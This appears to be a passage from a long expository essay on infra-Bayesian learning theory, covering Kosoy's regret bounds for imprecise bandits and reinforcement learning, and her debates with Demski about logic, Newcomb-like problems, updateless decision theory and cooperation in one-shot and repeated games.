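The Nirvana trick gives an answer for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. For repeated games, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces infinite rewards with semi-environments, in which the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss, and when it contradicts a prediction, that branch disappears and adds no loss. In the noisy game above, each round with a wrong prediction multiplies the remaining probability by 0.99. After 500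 such rounds, less than 1% is left, so wrong predictions can't keep the agent's average loss high for long. A written proof covers repeated games where pseudocausality holds.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proves regret bounds for a different kind of problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, or "arm", and each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set every round. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema. Kosoy's algorithm assumes that nature will make the worst choice, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It finds the most favourable hypothesis that it hasn't ruled out and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes allow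 it to rule out more hypotheses. Over N rounds its regret grows roughly as √N, or as the logarithm of N if the hypotheses are far enough apart in a certain sense.

These bounds require each hypothesis to be a set of linear equations about average outcomes, such as "beach and cinema trips add up to 10,000". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of problems, close to simple inequalities, in which regret must grow at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), where D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, the exponent is 0.9, so the learner barely improves. This weakens her answer on pessimism, because a hypothesis that bounds a risk is naturally an inequality.

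Appel and Kosoy showed that inequalities are manageable in at least one important setting, where an agent moves among a finite number of observable states in repeated episodes. Earlier work had achieved regret of about T^(2/3) over T episodes, and they reduced this to about √T. Ignoring constants, regret over a million episodes falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Their method adapts an idea from logical induction by estimating outcomes with a prediction market. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, and another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward. They also found a general measure of which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than T. They did not try to make the computations fast.

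*Ambiguous Online Learning* examines whether incomplete hypotheses can improve prediction when there are no rewards. The learner predicts a set of possible labels for each case. It makes a mistake if the set omits the true label or includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is always either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N. In the classical theory, where every case has one correct label, only the constant and linear rates occur. The number of mistakes can also grow much faster with the number of hypotheses when they are incomplete. With 1,000 classical hypotheses, a learner can always keep to at most nine mistakes, but Kosoy gives a class of 1,000 incomplete ones that can force 999. The results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and that each hypothesis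 gives sets of labels without probabilities.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the arms and the outcomes each form a geometric ball and the hypotheses are again linear equations. The algorithm's regret grows as about √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it.

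Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limitation because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes.

None of these papers gives an efficient learner for the full range of decision problems that motivated the framework. Repeated counterfactual mugging, for instance, needs models with hidden states. In 2023 Kosoy thought it very likely that an algorithm with a good regret bound existed for such models, but nobody had proposed one. A standard bandit algorithm could treat every policy as a separate arm, but she dismissed this as blind trial and error. If an agent chooses between two actions after each of 20 possible observations, that algorithm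 has more than a million arms to try.

### Would a Bayesian with UDT do as well?

Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent that follows UDT can't have the right hypothesis when its environment contains something that predicts it. She therefore doesn't consider it an adequate substitute for an infra-Bayesian agent, even if infra-Bayesian agents mostly act as UDT recommends. On AXRP, she also said that nobody had given UDT a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

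*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes, and decides which one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, wins $1.10 if he answers correctly, loses $1 if he is wrong, and may decline to bet. He assumes that his answers don't affect the truth, so he expects to gain an average of 5 cents per bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he would get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way that Omega might choose its question. In the worst case any bet loses money, so she declines.

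The example is less damaging to UDT than to Bob. A UDT agent could also decline if it had a hypothesis in which Omega's choice depended on its policy. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to know how Omega chooses.

A commenter on the same post questioned whether an agent needs to be able to compute a hypothesis in order to learn it. Suppose a hidden function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are hard to compute in general, but the agent can find out which function it is by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. An agent that knows little about the world needs a very broad class of hypotheses, and it is implausible that such a class could both be learnable and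 include an exact description of the universe.

### Doubts about the programme, and the missing prior

A mathematician who spent three and a half months studying the framework, with Kosoy as mentor, published a mostly critical review in 2023. The reviewer found many definitions and conjectures but very few proofs that infra-Bayesian agents had some good property that AIXI lacked. Still, the reviewer thought the framework handled Newcomb-like problems well and improved on classical learning theory when the true environment was not among the hypotheses. The reviewer advised newcomers to try these problems on their own before spending months on Kosoy and Appel's mathematics. The bandit and reinforcement learning papers have since supplied some of the missing theorems, so the complaint about proofs is now weaker.

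The reviewer's other main doubt was whether theories of ideal agents would help with real ones. Napoleon, for example, had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence, but a better theory of optimization would not have helped his teacher raise him to be peaceful. Kosoy expects advanced AI systems to approximate the ideal closely enough for the theory to be informative. A regret bound can't show whether they will, because it applies only to algorithms that satisfy it.

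Another limit is that a hypothesis, or law, specifies only which histories each policy could lead to, not how the environment produces them. A predictor that runs the agent's code and a lookup table that always gives the same predictions are therefore the same environment to the agent. This matters if the agent should care about more than what it observes. Kosoy said on AXRP that human values may not be expressible in terms of a person's inputs and outputs, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is partly an attempt to address this.

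Traps are as much of a problem for infra-Bayesianism as for classical learning theory, and Kosoy had only early ideas about them when the review appeared. Results on metacognitive agents and on cooperation between agents are also preliminary.

The largest gap is the lack of a prior that an agent could use. Such a prior would have to include enough incomplete hypotheses for some of them to be both true and useful in an unfamiliar world, and the agent would have to be able to compute with it. AIXI's prior is broad enough but uncomputable. Kosoy and Pathak study a computable class of hypotheses, which is very narrow. Most of their hardness results arise because planning, or finding the best action, is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. A usable prior therefore has to make planning easy, but that is not enough, because Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class in which planning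 is easy and learning is still computationally hard.

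## The case for keeping logic, and Kosoy's answers

Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to find the best move in any position, but will still lose to anyone who has practised. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wants a theory of agents to explain how thinking closes this gap. In the comments on Finnveden's post, he agreed with Kosoy that nobody should separate learning from deciding, and within weeks he wrote an essay in reply to her. He hoped that learning theory could itself show why an agent benefits from studying logic, and he wasn't defending the approach that Kosoy had called confused.

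### Does an agent need logic?

Kosoy had told Demski that predictive accuracy is enough to judge a hypothesis, because a hypothesis must ultimately be about what the agent will perceive. On this view, the logical relations among its internal statements don't matter. Demski asked why, in that case, an agent should care about prediction. An agent could keep a stock of strategies and score each by the reward it has earned, without requiring forecasts from any of them. If forecasting helps, a strategy can do it internally. He suspected that the usual regret bounds might give no reason to prefer agents that learn a model of the world. Yet an agent that predicts can learn a great deal by watching before it ever acts, and he thought a theory of intelligence should account for that.

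His explanation was that prediction is a useful proxy for reward. An agent may find it hard to learn directly how to earn reward, but every new observation tests its predictions. Hypotheses that predict well also turn out to guide action well. Reasoning about computations could be another proxy. An agent can practice by guessing what small programs will output and checking the answers, which improves its reasoning before it needs it. Demski suspects that an agent that plays chess well soon after learning the rules has learned from simulated games. It needs experience of the world to learn the rules, but after that its progress should depend on how long it can think.

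Kosoy replied that he was describing what happens inside an algorithm, whereas she wanted to know which desideratum the algorithm satisfies. Her regret bounds are stated only in terms of reward. Prediction appears in her proofs, because posterior sampling learns a model. She knew of no comparable result connecting logic to reward, but said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. If inventing maths puzzles helps an agent, she argued, someone should specify what the advantage is.

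She then proposed a way to do this, which she called Turing reinforcement learning, and said their discussion had inspired it. The agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world by referring to a program, for instance that some physical process always gives the same results as that program. The agent decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a hypothesis is either in the agent's prior or not.

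Suppose, for example, that the agent earns a reward whenever it quickly names the product of two numbers on a screen. A program that repeatedly adds the first number to itself is very short, so the agent can guess from a few cases that it gives the right answers. But the program is too slow for large numbers. Long multiplication is fast but takes a longer program, so the agent would need many more cases to identify it by observation alone. With a computer, the agent can compare the two programs in its spare time and learn that they agree. It can then use the fast one after seeing only a few rewards.

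Kosoy sketched a desideratum from this that treats computations and observations as separate kinds of evidence. The agent should learn to exploit any combination of a mathematical hypothesis and a physical one, given enough computations for the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis and enough observations for the complexity of the physical one. She called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the bounds.

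Demski said it captured some of what he meant. He wanted the agent to test ways of reasoning on programs it could run, then apply the successful ones to programs it couldn't. He had never intended the agent to use proofs as a substitute for running slow programs. Kosoy thought testing reasoning this way had merit as well, but saw no need to study it with formal logic. She had accepted that agents can gain by reasoning before they observe, and had restated the claim without mentioning logic.

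Kosoy and Demski still disagreed about what a theory has to cover. People can estimate how likely an unproved statement of arithmetic is to be true, and Demski wants to know what it means to do this well. He wants this even though logical induction, the best answer so far, is far too slow to use. He was also reluctant to restrict the agent to programs that eventually stop, because any such restriction might exclude something it could learn from. Kosoy's later definition of learning doesn't require an agent to learn anything about programs that run forever.

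Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) drew on both sides in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, which may include bets on remote digits of π. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the reward for following them. A rational agent must keep testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor would, but it does so by tracking rewards.

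### A predictor weaker than the agent

Demski's hardest case for Kosoy was a version of Newcomb's problem known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out whether the opaque box is full before choosing, and once it knows, it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. But a predictor that can foresee this reasoning leaves the box empty, so the agent's extra computing power costs it $1,000,000.

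Demski worried that a learning agent would never settle on a choice in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. While taking both boxes, it would expect more money from taking one under the hypothesis that its choice controls the predictor. After switching, it would expect $1,000 more from taking both under the hypothesis that its choice makes no difference.

Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and will converge to one-boxing. If the predictor studies only the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will converge to two-boxing. She doubted that the second case was a fair test. She had once joked that a "predictor" could be a single line of code that always defects,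 with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter, and was willing to drop the purely logical versions of the problem as desiderata.

He then changed the example so that learning from the predictor's responses wouldn't help. Suppose the agent meets the predictor so rarely, and discounts the future so steeply, that $1,000 now outweighs anything it could gain at the next meeting. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box last time, the agent must value a dollar at the next meeting at less than a thousandth of a dollar now. At each meeting, the agent prefers to take both boxes, but it also wishes it had been predictable enough to find the box full, and it would commit to taking one box next time if it could. Demski thought the agent could regret not having been a one-boxer, and that the right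 definition of regret would let it learn to be one.

Kosoy replied that this agent *should* take both boxes, because it cares mostly about the first round and one-boxing there gives up money for later money it hardly values. Demski conceded this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed or random. But he also imagined a predictor that reads the agent's code, thinks for a while and is likely to be right the first time. If this is the last such problem the agent will face, it has no future reward to protect, and the predictor can foresee this. If both sides know which round is last, the incentive to one-box can unravel backwards through many earlier rounds as well.

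Kosoy objected that an agent much stronger than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so Demski couldn't assume that the predictor would be right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no reason to. His own solution was for the agent to decide early in its deliberation, while a slow predictor could still follow it, and go on thinking afterwards. To learn that deciding early works better, the agent would spend the first part of its thinking time practising on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind. He admitted that the agent might learn this too late, and that two-boxing would then probably be the best it could do.

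Kosoy called the proposal "sort of reasonable" and showed how an agent with a computer could learn something similar. In her version, the predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to copy. In that case, the predictor may assume that the agent will take both boxes, and so leave the box empty. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it runs no such program and takes one box, the box will be full. That hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 a round, so if the predictor can't be exploited, the agent will learn to leave its own computer idle when it faces such a predictor.

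The construction requires a prior in which running a program can affect the outside world, and Kosoy noted that such a prior has a drawback. The construction also needs many rounds, so it produces the behaviour Demski wanted in a repeated game but not in a single, final encounter.

### Committing too early

In the same thread, Demski questioned Kosoy's 2019 remedy for counterfactual mugging, which was to let the agent commit in advance. He objected that an agent able to bind itself might do so before it knew much about the world, and then suffer for it forever. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time, perhaps one chosen by the agent. She didn't claim that every sophisticated agent needs the ability to commit, because she wasn't convinced that counterfactual mugging was a fair problem. Demski thought expiry would usually work, except in games where each player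 gains by committing before the other. He wanted to judge any commitment scheme by whether it led to a good regret bound.

Infra-Bayesian agents later turned out to pay the mugger without an outside commitment. But Demski's worry still applies to them in another form, because an updateless agent is in effect committed from the start to whatever policy is best according to its prior. He developed this point in August 2024 in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. In his example, the predictor tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. UDT's calculation is the same each time, so it pays forever. Demski expected many readers to feel by the hundredth week that they were throwing money away for the sake of a world that never existed, and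 to feel this more strongly if the predictor had used a digit of π instead of a coin.

His other example is more damaging. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. An updateless agent that finds itself on Earth will still try to please the lizards, and so may refuse to pay the mugger. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. Demski concluded that the claim that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging assumes the agent has learned which problem it faces, and that UDT may prevent the agent from acting on what it has learned. Kosoy had made this complaint about decision theory in 2019, and Demski applied it to UDT, the theory he had most wanted to keep.

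One commenter replied that for every world that rewards updating, there might be another that punishes it, so the effects could cancel. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. He thought an agent with a broad prior would often be swayed more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own.

Demski explored a remedy called Eventual Learning, which lets the agent's prior catch up slowly with its observations. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT using a prior updated on only its first *f*(*t*) observations, where *f* grows without limit but can lag far behind *t*. The agent can then pay in muggings that use new coins, and will eventually stop paying for the old toss. Demski didn't firmly endorse this as a rule of rationality. Another commenter objected that it only moves the trade-off, because the agent gives up the benefits of not updating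 whenever it updates. Demski replied that in a long series of offers, an agent can accept some and refuse others.

Kosoy joined the discussion in December 2025 with a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. She agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and compared the conflict to the problem of traps. She proposed that an agent rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic. A physical experiment can do permanent harm, whereas an agent can repeat a calculation as often as it likes if running it has no side effects. She said an agent built this way would stop paying a mugger who kept reusing one digit of π, but would keep paying one who used a new digit each time, given a suitable definition of "new".

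This partly answers Demski, because it covers the digit of π, where his intuition was strongest. But an agent that stays updateless about physics would presumably still pay for the single coin toss, and Lizard World is also a hypothesis about the physical world. Kosoy believes her learning condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not proved it.

### Games played once

Logical decision theories attracted many people because they recommend one-boxing, and cooperating with a similar agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the game is played only once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A commenter in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* asked Kosoy why she concentrated on repeated games.

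Kosoy answered partly that agents need evidence to learn from, as she had argued in 2019. The rest of her answer drew on Demski's claim that "in logical time, all games are iterated games". An agent about to play a game once can first think through many similar games and learn from each. In 2019 Kosoy had called Demski's talk of getting things right on the first try "the wrong way to look at it". Now she wrote that she found the claim about logical time even more powerful than she had realized.

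She had found one example of it during the original exchange. Two players each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code. The run may end at any step, so each program must always have an answer ready, and its current answer counts as its move when the run ends. One program starts by answering "cooperate", simulates its opponent and then copies the opponent's answers. If the chance of stopping at each step is small enough, a player whose opponent uses this program can't do better by using a different one. The game is played once, but the programs respond to each other over many steps of computation, as players in a repeated game do over many rounds.

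Kosoy's general solution is the metacognitive agent, which learns in two stages. In one version, a learning program first runs thought experiments without access to the outside world, by sending computations to a simulator and studying the results. It then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the world in real time. The learning program can experiment freely in the first stage because nothing there does lasting damage, and it can teach the controller how to behave where real traps may exist. The amount of computing time in the first stage corresponds to Demski's logical time.

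Such an agent learns that reasoning from axioms is useful, and which axioms are useful, the same way it learns anything else, so deduction needs no special status. This is why Kosoy can accept so much of Demski's case without making logic the foundation.

Demski had attached a condition to his idea, which he credited to Jack Gallagher. Theorists should analyse a decision problem as part of a sequence, but the agent shouldn't be told what the sequence is. He had designed a rule that handled counterfactual mugging by checking how often the predictor had paid in training examples. It worked only if the human trainers chose the right examples, so the trainers were doing the hard part. A metacognitive agent would have to find relevant thought experiments for itself. Kosoy said she had only vague ideas about how an agent could learn what source code means by meeting many different agents and then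 use that knowledge in a single game against one of them.

Her other reason for studying repeated games was that they are less well understood than people assume. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two patient players can sustain cooperation if each copies the other's last move. But constant defection is also stable, and if both know when the game will end, it is the only exact equilibrium. An infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee itself only the payoff from mutual defection. To do so, it has to learn the rules but doesn't need to learn anything about the other player. The theory of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer similarly allows cooperation without ensuring it.

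*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which a trainee researcher expanded from a draft by Kosoy, argues that two infra-Bayesian agents in a repeated game will typically, though not always, reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where neither can gain without the other losing. In a 2019 thread, Kosoy doubted that anyone should expect this of good agents, while Demski thought it was reasonable to demand it of agents running the same algorithm. She moved towards his view later in the thread, after finding what she thought was a provable special case.

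Efficiency doesn't settle who gets what. Suppose that each of three players can pay $3 to give all three $2 each. If two pay and one doesn't, the payers gain $1 each and the third gains $4. This is efficient, and the payers do better than the zero they could guarantee by refusing, so three infra-Bayesian agents might end up there. With only two players, a lone payer would lose $1, which rules out that outcome. Kosoy expects an agent's prior to determine how hard it bargains.

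She had not written a full proof when she described these results in the debate thread. She thought the case of hypotheses without probabilities was fairly straightforward, and that the general case "might be quite hairy". The argument also depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm that she didn't yet fully understand, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling* presents only an informal sketch. Even if the proof works, the agents reach agreement by something close to trial and error. They don't appear to learn how their opponents think, which an agent would need to do to cooperate with a stranger whose code it can read and whom it will meet only once.
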